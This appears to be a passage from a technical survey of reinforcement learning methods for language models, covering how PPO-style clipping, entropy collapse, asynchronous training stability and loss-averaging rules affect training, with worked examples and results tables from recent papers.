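PPO's condition $|\rho_t - 1| \le \epsilon$ replaces this average with the value for one sampled token. That value depends heavily on the token's initial probability, as two examples from Qi and colleagues show. The table's last column uses a limit of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, and both rows assume that the advantage favours the change.

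| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | PPO with ε = 0.2 | Change in probability | Limit of 0.05 on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | Stops the gradient | 0.0099 | Keeps the gradient |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | Keeps the gradient | 0.19 | Stops the gradient |

Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) removes a token's gradient when both the token's probability has moved in the direction its advantage favours and the divergence between the old and current policies exceeds a limit $\delta$. Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary would take too much memory, so one version considers only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes the resulting limit as one on the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi_\theta - \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}| \le \delta$.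 The two-outcome version cannot detect shifts among the other tokens. A second version tracks the most likely tokens separately.

Qi and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on the improvement in expected reward. For responses of $T$ tokens, the improvement is at least the gain that the update predicts minus

$$2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\,\big(D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}\big)^2,$$

where $\xi$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value and $D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}$ is the largest divergence at any point in any response. The predicted gain can't exceed $2\,\xi\,T D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}$, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if $D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}$ is below $1/(T-1)$. For 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.001. The unlikely token in the table changes by almost ten times as much, so the theory gives no assurance that such a change is safe. If a token became this much more probable at every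 position, it would appear about ten times in each 1,000-token response, compared with once in every ten responses before.

Qi and colleagues report that DPPO trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model faster, more stably and to a higher accuracy than GRPO, as measured on AIME 2024. It did so without replaying the experts that the generating software had used.

### Tighter limits and collapse

Tighter clipping did not reliably prevent collapse in experiments that YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*. It should have made collapse less likely if, as all these methods assume, training becomes unstable when the policy moves too far from the one that generated the data. In one experiment, they tightened the lower limit while training SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on OTT-QA, a set of questions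 that require searches through text and tables. The tighter limit removed more of the updates that lowered a token's probability, but training still collapsed. Tighter limits also failed to make training reliably stable for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model trained with GRPO and a Gemma 3 model of the same size trained with DAPO.

The size of the change in these tests is uncertain, because the paper's main text describes a lower value of the setting as tighter clipping, while the caption to its additional examples describes a higher value as tighter. Both passages describe the more heavily clipped run as no more stable.

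YSS and colleagues attribute the result to the kind of token that clipping removes from the update. Suppose the next token can be X, Y or Z, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. If the policy samples Z in a wrong answer, a small step on the three scores behind these probabilities lowers the probabilities of Z and Y and raises that of X, so the policy becomes more certain. If it samples X in a wrong answer, the step lowers the probability of X and raises the other two, so the policy becomes less certain. Ratios vary most for unlikely tokens, so a tighter lower limit mostly removes updates that make the policy more certain, and the remaining updates push it towards random text.

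To check this, they trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics with only one kind of token at a time. They call a token likely if its probability is at least $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)^2$, which is 0.485 in the example.

| Tokens used for training | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Likely, positive advantage | Stable, but the reward soon stopped rising |
| Unlikely, positive advantage | Collapse into random text |
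| Likely, negative advantage | Collapse into random text |
| Unlikely, negative advantage | Early improvement, then collapse into repetitive text |

Training on both kinds of token with a positive advantage was stable and worked about as well as DAPO. The resulting method, winner advantage policy optimisation (WAPO), ignores all responses with a negative advantage and keeps only the upper clipping limit. In tests on 12 settings (three models and four datasets), WAPO and GSPO never collapsed, while GRPO collapsed in one setting and DAPO in six. WAPO was better than the other methods on most of the search questions, but slightly worse than the best of them on most of the mathematics.

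When YSS and colleagues tuned these baselines, the best $\epsilon$ for GRPO was 9, almost as loose as the 10 that DeepSeek chose for DeepSeek-R1. For GSPO it was 0.2, about 500 times the upper limit that the Qwen developers chose. At 0.2, a 1,000-token response would have to become $10^{79}$ times as probable before clipping began. Limits this loose clipped almost nothing, yet both methods were stable in nearly all settings. The models were small, and YSS and colleagues trained only small added matrices instead of all the weights, so full training of a large model may need tighter limits.

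### Clipping with stale data

Asynchronous training is a harder case for clipping, because the current policy can differ greatly from the one that generated the data even before an update begins. If a token's ratio is already 1.5 at that point and its advantage is positive, PPO gives it no gradient.

*Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes a common remedy for old data, which uses two ratios. The first corrects for the difference between the policy that generated the data and a more recent snapshot of the policy being trained. The second compares the current policy with that snapshot, and only this ratio is clipped. Clipping then limits how far the policy moves from the snapshot, without penalising tokens for the age of the data. A stricter alternative computes one ratio for the whole response and accepts or rejects all of it.

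Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary clipping alone in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on MATH, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.2 and a small KL penalty. The generating machines received new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The table gives the number of updates before the training reward suddenly dropped. The number was the same for both models.

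| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates between refreshes. Runs were stable when this product was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was at least $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse depended only on the learning rate, and the product of the two was always $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, which Song and colleagues refreshed every 16 updates, followed the same pattern with a product of $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$. The collapse times are approximate because they recorded a collapse only at a refresh. With 32 updates between refreshes, a recorded time of 32 means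 that the policy failed within the first 32 updates.

Some runs improved before they failed, so a long period of rising reward does not prove that training is stable. Lowering the learning rate to just below the boundary did more than delay the failure. With 32 updates between refreshes, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after 320 updates at a rate of $10^{-7}$, but trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing at $8 \times 10^{-8}$.

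How clipping works helps explain why it did not prevent these failures. Song and colleagues show that, close to the old policy, clipping removes only gradients that would push the policy further in the direction it has already moved. It therefore opposes drift, but only for tokens that have passed a limit. Each refresh moves the limits to the new policy, so a token's probability can rise by 20% in one cycle and another 20% in the next. AdamW also rescales the steps in these runs, so removing some tokens' gradients need not make the steps much smaller.

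In Song and colleagues' model of the collapse, the policy drifts in a steady direction, at a speed set by the learning rate, until it leaves the region where the training objective is reliable. The model fits the collapse times, but they did not measure the drift directly. They used the usual clipping limit of 0.2 in every run, and a narrower limit might move the boundary. At 0.2, the runs became stable only when the learning rate was lower or the generating machines received new weights more often.

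## Entropy collapse: the share of clipping and the share of reward

Clipping affects how varied a policy's responses are, because it cancels some updates that would raise the probability of unlikely tokens and others that would lower it. In many RLVR runs, the policy's entropy falls towards zero early in training and sampled responses to the same prompt become nearly identical, which researchers call entropy collapse. The reward usually rises and then levels off during entropy collapse, whereas it dropped suddenly in the failures at the end of the last section.

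### Measuring the fall

The usual measure is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged within each response and then over the $N$ responses in a batch:

$$\hat{\mathcal{H}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \mathcal{H}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{i,t})\big).$$

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Entropy varies widely between positions in a response, which the average entropy does not show. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that entropy is highest at words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however".

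Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with a clipping limit of 0.2 and no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. A curve with two constants, $a$ and $b$, fitted the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy:

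$$R = -a\, e^{\mathcal{H}} + b.$$

On this curve, lowering the entropy from 1 to 0.1 raises accuracy by $1.61a$, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0 adds only $0.11a$. Accuracy cannot exceed $b - a$, the value at zero entropy. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

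They concluded that the policy trades entropy for accuracy. The constants hardly changed when they used other methods of computing advantages, but the clipping limit stayed the same, so this doesn't show that the fall in entropy is independent of the update rule.

### Why rewarding correct answers lowers entropy

A language model computes a score $z_a$ for each possible next token $a$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A small change in the scores changes the entropy at that position by approximately

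$$\Delta \mathcal{H} \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big(\log \pi_\theta(a),\ \Delta z_a\big).$$

Entropy therefore falls when the scores of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely tokens. In an idealised update called the natural policy gradient, each score changes by the learning rate $\eta$ times the token's advantage, so $\Delta \mathcal{H} \approx -\eta \operatorname{Cov}(\log \pi_\theta, A)$. The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each change by the token's probability, but entropy usually still moves in the same direction.

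Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and only one of them leads to a correct answer.

| Token that leads to a correct answer | Advantage of the likely token | Advantage of the unlikely token | Covariance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely token | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.22 | Falls |
| Unlikely token | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.22 | Rises |

A pretrained model is right more often when it is confident, so the first case is more common. Cui and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on fresh responses only, without the clipped loss. They treated each response as a single action and found that the covariance stayed positive throughout, but was larger early in training, when entropy fell quickly, than later. It was also larger for easy prompts than for hard ones. This run used no clipping, so entropy can collapse without it.

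Part of this fall may be harmless. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of whole responses by whether the answer is correct. If the policy is right with probability $p$,

$$\mathcal{H} = h(p) + p\,\mathcal{H}_{+} + (1-p)\,\mathcal{H}_{-},$$

where $\mathcal{H}_{+}$ and $\mathcal{H}_{-}$ are the entropies among correct and among wrong responses, and $h(p)$ is the entropy of being right or wrong, at most 0.69. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on MATH, $\mathcal{H}_{-}$ was usually several times larger than $\mathcal{H}_{+}$. If $\mathcal{H}_{+}$ is 100 and $\mathcal{H}_{-}$ is 300, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% lowers the total from about 260 to 140, even though the correct answers are exactly as varied as before. This shift alone cannot explain a fall in pass@k, which requires a loss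 of correct answers.

### Separating the reward from clipping

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the formula to an update with clipping. Let $S(a) = -\log \pi_\theta(a) - \mathcal{H}$ be the amount by which a token is more surprising than average, so that $S$ is positive for unlikely tokens. For the natural policy gradient, the change in entropy at one position is approximately proportional to

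$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A\,S]}_{\text{reward}} \;+\; \underbrace{p_{\text{low}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-A,0)\,S \mid \text{low}\big]}_{\text{clip-low}} \;-\; \underbrace{p_{\text{high}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(A,0)\,S \mid \text{high}\big]}_{\text{clip-high}}.$$

$p_{\text{low}}$ is the probability that a token drawn from the current policy has a ratio below the lower limit, and $p_{\text{high}}$ is the probability that its ratio is above the upper limit. The reward term is the negative covariance from before. The other two terms undo the part of the update that clipping cancels.

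If the clipped tokens are unlikely ones, clip-high lowers entropy and clip-low raises it, relative to an unclipped update. Clip-high stops unlikely tokens with positive advantages from gaining more probability, which would spread the distribution out. Clip-low stops unlikely tokens with negative advantages from losing more probability, which would concentrate the distribution.

These signs reverse if clipping acts mainly on likely tokens. At a position where one token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65 and the surprise of the likely token is 0.69, so its $S$ is −1.96. Clip-high preserves entropy here if it stops the likely token's probability from rising.

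Park and colleagues therefore assume that the distribution has a "heavy head": one token holds nearly all the probability. With the usual limit, clip-high cannot affect such a token. Clip-low can affect a token with probability 0.95 only if that probability falls to 0.76, which would require the combined probability of the other tokens to grow almost fivefold. A small update rarely changes the probabilities that much, so the clipped tokens are the unlikely ones.

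They measured how often the assumption holds while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of positions where the most likely token has at least a given probability.

| Training step | At least 0.7 | At least 0.9 | At least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| 120 | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| 360 | 97% | 92% | 86% |

For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the formal proof applies only where the most likely token has a probability of at least about 98.7%. Most positions meet this requirement, but they have little entropy to lose. Much of the policy's entropy lies at the other positions, where the evidence for the signs comes from experiments. The proof also covers only a single idealised step on one sampled token.

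### Random rewards and a matched test

If the reward is random, the advantage is unrelated to the token and the reward term averages to zero. Any systematic change in entropy must come from the rest of the update. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K prompts and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. With both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy fell. Loosening clip-high or tightening clip-low raised entropy, and with clip-high switched off, entropy increased during training. These effects had the same direction with a KL penalty of 0.001.

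Entropy also fell under equal clipping limits in small Llama and OLMo models, and in the Qwen model when its rewards were drawn from a normal distribution or from biased coin flips. The effect therefore isn't specific to Qwen models, some of which become more accurate when trained on random rewards.

The effects of equal upper and lower clipping limits on entropy do not cancel out, probably because updates change log probabilities, and the limits are not equally far away on that scale. A token's log probability must rise by 0.18 to reach a ratio of 1.2, but fall by 0.22 to reach 0.8. Tokens whose probability has risen also have more weight in the gradient than tokens whose probability has fallen.

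As a control, Park and colleagues used the same Qwen architecture with random initial weights, which gives every token nearly the same probability. Entropy varied by no more than 0.00006 throughout the run, as the theory predicts for a policy without a heavy head. The control is less decisive than it looks, because the ratios also moved very little. Clipping almost never occurred at the usual limit of 0.2, so they had to lower the limit to 0.02.

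Their most careful test used correct rewards and AdamW, which was also used in the actual training runs. They started from Qwen2.5-3B checkpoints at three stages of three training runs. From each checkpoint, they made one ordinary update, then copied the weights, optimiser state and data. They applied a second update to each copy with no clipping, only clip-low, only clip-high, or both, and measured entropy on the same stored text, almost 400,000 tokens in all.

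| Clipping rule added | Change in entropy without the other rule (thousandths) | Change with the other rule (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-low | +0.54 | +0.64 |
| Clip-high | −1.57 | −1.48 |

Using both rules lowered entropy by 0.94 thousandths compared with using neither. Everything else was identical, so this is strong evidence that ordinary clipping contributes to entropy collapse. The comparison doesn't give clipping's share of the total fall in entropy, because it leaves out the fall that happens without clipping.

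### Correct rewards

In a full run with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct again had higher entropy without clip-high than with ordinary clipping, and it had lower entropy without clip-low. But entropy still fell during training without clip-high, even though the same setting, with only clip-low active, had increased entropy under random rewards. The correct rewards therefore reduced entropy more than clip-low increased it. Park and colleagues attribute the reward's effect to the suppression of wrong lines of reasoning.

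They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the DAPO mathematics problems, with three runs per setting. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests and the standard deviation across runs.

| Clipping | pass@32 | mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| Without clip-low | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
| Without clip-high | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |

Pass@32 tended to fall during training, but it ended 5 points higher without clip-high than with ordinary clipping. Mean@32, the average accuracy of single answers, was practically unchanged, so the policy solved more of the problems at least once but was not right more often. The pass@32 gain is a little over twice its standard error, which is suggestive for three runs. It was largest on AIME 2024, at 12 points. On MATH-500, the score without clip-high was 2.6 points lower but varied by 11 points between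 runs.

Removing clip-low had a weaker effect. The differences of 3.3 points in pass@32 and 2.4 points in mean@32 agree with the theory, but the pass@32 difference is well within the variation between runs.

### Reconciling the thresholds

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, agree with these results, although their wording can suggest otherwise. They report that raising either clipping threshold slows entropy collapse. Their lower threshold is the limit on the ratio itself, $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$, so raising it from 0.80 to 0.88 lowers $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ from 0.2 to 0.12 and makes clip-low act sooner. Raising the upper threshold, $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, makes clip-high act later. According to Park and colleagues, both changes should raise entropy.

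Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems. The table lists their settings from the highest entropy to the lowest.

| Setting | Range without clipping | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Looser clip-high | 0.80 to 1.28 | Rose |
| No clipping | Unlimited | Fell |
| Tighter clip-low | 0.88 to 1.20 | Fell |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.80 to 1.20 | Fell |
| Looser clip-low | 0.72 to 1.20 | Fell most |

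Entropy fell even without clipping, but less than with the ordinary limits, which is consistent with the net loss in the matched AdamW test. Entropy was highest with a loose upper limit and an ordinary lower one, so in this model clip-low was apparently strong enough to reverse the fall. In the 3-billion-parameter model of Park and colleagues, it wasn't strong enough to do so even with clip-high switched off. The relative effects of reward and clipping on entropy therefore vary with the model and the data.

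Jin and colleagues also changed the number of updates per batch from one to four. More updates made entropy fall faster with ordinary clipping limits and rise faster with the looser upper limit. Clipping is a natural explanation for both effects, because the ratios start at 1 and need several updates to reach a limit. Training on fewer or less varied problems left the policy with lower entropy, although about 600 problems gave roughly the same accuracy as 17,000.

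### Noise, shared credit and the KL penalty

Chance alone can also lower entropy. Huang and colleagues studied a procedure in which the policy samples responses, receives a reward of 1 for all of them and trains on them without a baseline. The average update is zero, but each update depends on which responses the policy sampled. Suppose two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, and chance moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, in either order. Averaged over the two cases, each token's probability is still 0.5, but the entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 in both. The next update starts from the new probabilities, so these losses accumulate.

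The proof requires entropy to be a concave function of the weights along each update. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities but not always in a network's weights, so the result isn't guaranteed for language models. Entropy did fall in experiments with this procedure. Huang and colleagues then changed every reward to −1, which usually raises entropy because it penalises the most likely responses most often, but they still saw rare, pronounced drops in entropy.

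They then compared reinforcement learning with and without the usual noise-reducing methods of computing advantages. Entropy fell less with these methods, but the runs eventually reached similar training rewards, so part of the entropy loss was unnecessary for the reward. Park and colleagues use an approximation that omits this effect of noise because it depends on the square of the learning rate. Under random rewards, their reward term may therefore be zero even though noise still lowers entropy.

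*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation that conflicts with Park's. After 240 steps of GRPO on MATH, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was almost fully confident in its responses, whether right or wrong. The paper attributes this partly to clipping that lets probabilities drift upwards but cuts off large enough decreases.

This would explain the loss of entropy only if clipping mainly stopped likely tokens from losing probability. With a heavy head, it mainly stops unlikely tokens from losing probability, which raises entropy. The asymmetry is also less clear than Zhou and colleagues suggest, because clipping stops increases at the upper limit too. Rising confidence fits either explanation, but the matched test and the runs of Jin and colleagues changed the lower limit directly, and their results support the direction of the effect that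 Park reports.

Zhou and colleagues also point to the way GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result. The effects of correct and wrong answers on such tokens cancel out on average but not in any one batch, so the shared advantage probably reduces entropy mainly by adding noise.

The third part of their account is the KL penalty, which they say pulls reduced probabilities back towards the reference model. This should slow the collapse. Cui and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty stabilised entropy but made accuracy worse.

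### Remedies

The oldest remedy for entropy collapse is the entropy bonus in PPO's original objective. Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with other baselines. The bonus raises the probability of unlikely tokens whether or not they make sense in context, so higher entropy does not necessarily mean more useful variety.

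Jin and colleagues had better results with an adaptive version. They applied the bonus only when entropy was below a target, and raised its coefficient in fixed steps while entropy stayed below it. They set the target to the model's entropy before training. Entropy first fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. This is evidence against a strict reading of Cui's curve, in which accuracy can rise only if entropy falls.

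Cui and colleagues instead restrict a few tokens that contribute most to the fall. For each token in a batch, they calculate

$$c_i = \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i) - \operatorname{mean} \log \pi_\theta\big)\big(A_i - \operatorname{mean} A\big).$$

In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, this value averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Clip-Cov removes the gradient of a small random selection of tokens with high values, and KL-Cov penalises changes in the probabilities of the tokens with the highest values. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

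| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

The largest values of $c_i$ must mostly come from unlikely tokens in wrong answers, although people often describe these methods as restraining likely tokens with high advantages. If the average log probability is −0.5, a token with a probability near 1 and an advantage of 2.65 has a $c_i$ of only 1.3, while a token with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of −1 has a $c_i$ of 4.1. Clip-Cov therefore works partly like a tighter clip-low, stopping unlikely tokens from becoming rarer.

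Both methods also led to longer responses than ordinary GRPO did, although the reward was the same. *Reasoning with Exploration* describes a method that adds an entropy term to each token's advantage, and says that this term also encourages longer chains of reasoning. The method limits the size of the term and treats it as a constant, so the optimiser doesn't increase entropy directly. When a recipe includes any of these methods, longer answers are weak evidence that the reward alone taught the model to think for longer.

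Jin and colleagues trace entropy collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage and propose reweighting those tokens in the loss. They report that this regulates entropy and keeps accuracy competitive. The method is less selective than Clip-Cov because it also reweights unlikely tokens in correct answers, and making those tokens more likely increases entropy.

Changing the clipping limits requires no new term in the objective. Park and colleagues tried 15 combinations on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and found that they could adjust entropy over a continuous range by changing the two limits. Entropy remained stable with $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.15, but at 0.1 it exploded for all three upper limits they tried. This fits the account of YSS and colleagues, in which a tight lower limit can push the policy towards random text. Cui and colleagues found that Clip-Higher raised entropy and accuracy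 early on, but training then became unstable and accuracy declined.

Most of these remedies act on total entropy, which includes the variety of wrong answers. Huang and colleagues propose a KL penalty that applies only to correct answers. For each correct response in a group, they take the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model and subtract the average over the group's correct responses. In the earlier example, the penalty is zero if correct answers A and B both become twice as probable, but if A doubles and B halves, it pushes A's probability down and B's up.

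In their runs on MATH, this version with a coefficient of 1 preserved variety among correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and gave higher accuracy. Training without any KL penalty worked well on tests similar to the training data, but performance collapsed on a much harder set of competition problems.

### When low entropy does harm

Low entropy can stop learning. If all eight responses in a group follow the same reasoning, they usually receive the same reward, so a hard prompt that the policy might solve with a different approach contributes nothing. Zhou and colleagues note that responses to one prompt tend to fail in similar ways, so the chance of finding a correct answer is lower than it would be if the samples were independent.

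After training, the harm from low entropy depends on how people use the model. Across the 15 combinations of clipping limits, higher entropy correlated with higher pass@32 on GSM8K but had no clear relation to mean@32. A user who samples many answers and can check them loses more from low entropy than a user who wants a single answer.

The relation between entropy and performance also varies between tasks. Jin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between entropy and test scores over the course of training. On five mathematics tests, entropy's correlation with pass@64 was between 0.13 and 0.59, and its correlation with average accuracy was between −0.15 and 0.42. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the correlation with average accuracy was −0.89, so lower entropy went with higher accuracy. These correlations don't show that entropy caused the scores to change, because many other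 things change during training. Cui and colleagues likewise saw no consistent relation between accuracy and the entropy level their methods maintained.

Low entropy also makes a model's confidence less informative. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO, both correct and wrong responses were more probable and the gap in probability between them was smaller. A positive entropy bonus reduced this overconfidence, and a negative one, which speeds up the collapse, made it worse.

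## Averaging the loss over tokens, and length bias

After clipping the ratios, the program has one loss term per token, and it must combine these terms into a single number before computing a gradient. Responses differ in length, so the averaging method determines how much each token and each response counts. Researchers often blame the averaging when answers grow longer even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

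### Three ways to average

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss of token $t$ in response $i$, for a group of $G$ responses with lengths $T_1, \dots, T_G$. Three rules are in common use, with sums over all responses $i$ and their tokens $t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{sequence-mean:} \quad & \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \Big(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}\Big) \\
\text{token-mean:} \quad & \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t} \\
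\text{fixed-constant:} \quad & \frac{1}{G\,T_{\max}}\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}
\end{aligned}$$

*DeepSeekMath* defines GRPO with the sequence-mean, DAPO uses the token-mean, and Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed constant, usually based on the maximum allowed response length, $T_{\max}$.

The table applies the rules to the four earlier responses, with advantages of +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. It gives the weight of a single token, omitting a common factor of 1/4, with the maximum length set to 1,000 tokens.

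| Rule | A (100 tokens) | B (200) | C (300) | D (400) | Share of total weight on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-mean | +1/100 | +1/200 | −1/300 | −1/400 | 50% |
| Token-mean | +1/250 | +1/250 | −1/250 | −1/250 | 70% |
| Fixed-constant | +1/1000 | +1/1000 | −1/1000 | −1/1000 | 70% |

The sequence-mean gives every response the same total weight, so a token of A counts four times as much as a token of D, and the long wrong answer gets the smallest penalty per token. The token-mean gives every token the same weight, so D as a whole counts four times as much as A, and the two wrong answers together hold 70% of the weight.

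Within this group, the token-mean and the fixed constant differ only in scale, but they can weight tokens from different groups differently. If the program takes the token-mean of each group separately, a token in a group whose responses average 2,500 tokens has a tenth of the weight of a token in this group. If it takes the token-mean over a large batch, the total number of tokens changes little from one batch to the next, so the two rules are nearly equivalent.

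### Two meanings of length bias

Published accounts appear to contradict each other about which rule is biased. Liu and colleagues describe a length bias in the sequence-mean and remove it by dividing by a constant. *EviRover* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a length bias in the token-mean and adopts the sequence-mean to avoid it.

Liu and colleagues object to unequal weights for tokens, while Fan and colleagues object to unequal weights for responses. No rule can remove both imbalances unless all responses have the same length. Fan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that inspects images and searches the web before it locates or counts objects, and they worried that a few unusually long responses would dominate an update. Each of their updates used 16 responses. If 15 of these had 1,000 tokens each and one had 15,000, the long one would get half the weight under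 the token-mean.

Only the sequence-mean is biased in the statistical sense. The policy gradient is a sum over tokens, with no division by length, and dividing it by a fixed constant doesn't change its average direction. Long responses then have more influence on each update, which adds noise but doesn't change what training maximises. In practice, noisy updates may still train a model less well than slightly biased ones.

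*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) criticises the token-mean because its unequal response weights also let wrong answers dominate the update when they are longer than correct ones. As evidence, the paper shows that the loss of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed far above zero with the token-mean, but close to zero with the sequence-mean.

The loss value is less informative than it looks, because while the ratios are at 1, it is just the negative of the average advantage, weighted by the averaging rule. For the four responses, it is 0.4 with the token-mean and 0 with the sequence-mean. Adding the same constant to every token's advantage would shift the loss but leave the average gradient unchanged.

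### How the division affects length

The sequence mean multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ by $\hat{A}_i/T_i$, the advantage divided by the length of the response. It therefore favours shorter responses among those with the same positive advantage, and longer responses among those with the same negative advantage.

A simplified model shows how this changes response length. Suppose the policy writes each of the four responses 25% of the time, and one large step changes each response's log probability separately, in proportion to its weight per token. The table uses the same learning rate for the sequence-mean and the token-mean, chosen so that the step raises A's log probability by 1 under the sequence-mean.

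| Average length in tokens | Before the step | Sequence-mean | Token-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 150 | 138 | 150 |
| Wrong answers | 350 | 352 | 350 |
| All answers | 250 | 192 | 212 |

Both rules reduce the overall average, because the correct answers are the short ones and they become more common. Only the sequence-mean changes the average length within each kind of answer. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the change among wrong answers to one prompt is

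$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[T] = \eta \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(T, \frac{\hat{A}_-}{T}\right) = \eta\,|\hat{A}_-|\,\big(\mathbb{E}[T]\,\mathbb{E}[1/T] - 1\big),$$

where the averages are over the wrong answers. The expression in brackets is never negative, and it is zero only if all of them have the same length. For correct answers, the same calculation gives a decrease. The pressure is stronger when the lengths vary more.

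The formula therefore predicts longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones, but not necessarily a higher average length. With GRPO's normalised advantages, correct and wrong answers have equal total weight whatever the success rate, so both effects occur at the same time. If every response in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and there is no pressure on length, as *RL in Name Only?* points out.

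A real network cannot adjust each response separately. It cannot reliably predict at the start of an answer whether the answer will be right, so a tendency it learns from wrong answers, such as continuing instead of stopping, may spread to correct ones.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues derived Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", from the policy gradient. They start from the sum over tokens, subtract the group's average reward as a baseline, and put the result into PPO's clipped objective. Neither the response length nor the standard deviation appears in this derivation, so they leave out both:

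$$\frac{1}{G\,T_{\max}}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\tilde{A}_i\big), \qquad \tilde{A}_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G).$$

They also found the division by length in PPO implementations, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it. All five open-source implementations they checked (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) averaged the loss within each response. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where programs pack text into fixed-length sequences, so the average divides by a constant. Two groups used such implementations when they reproduced DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growth in response length with PPO, so their results don't rule out averaging as a cause of the growth.

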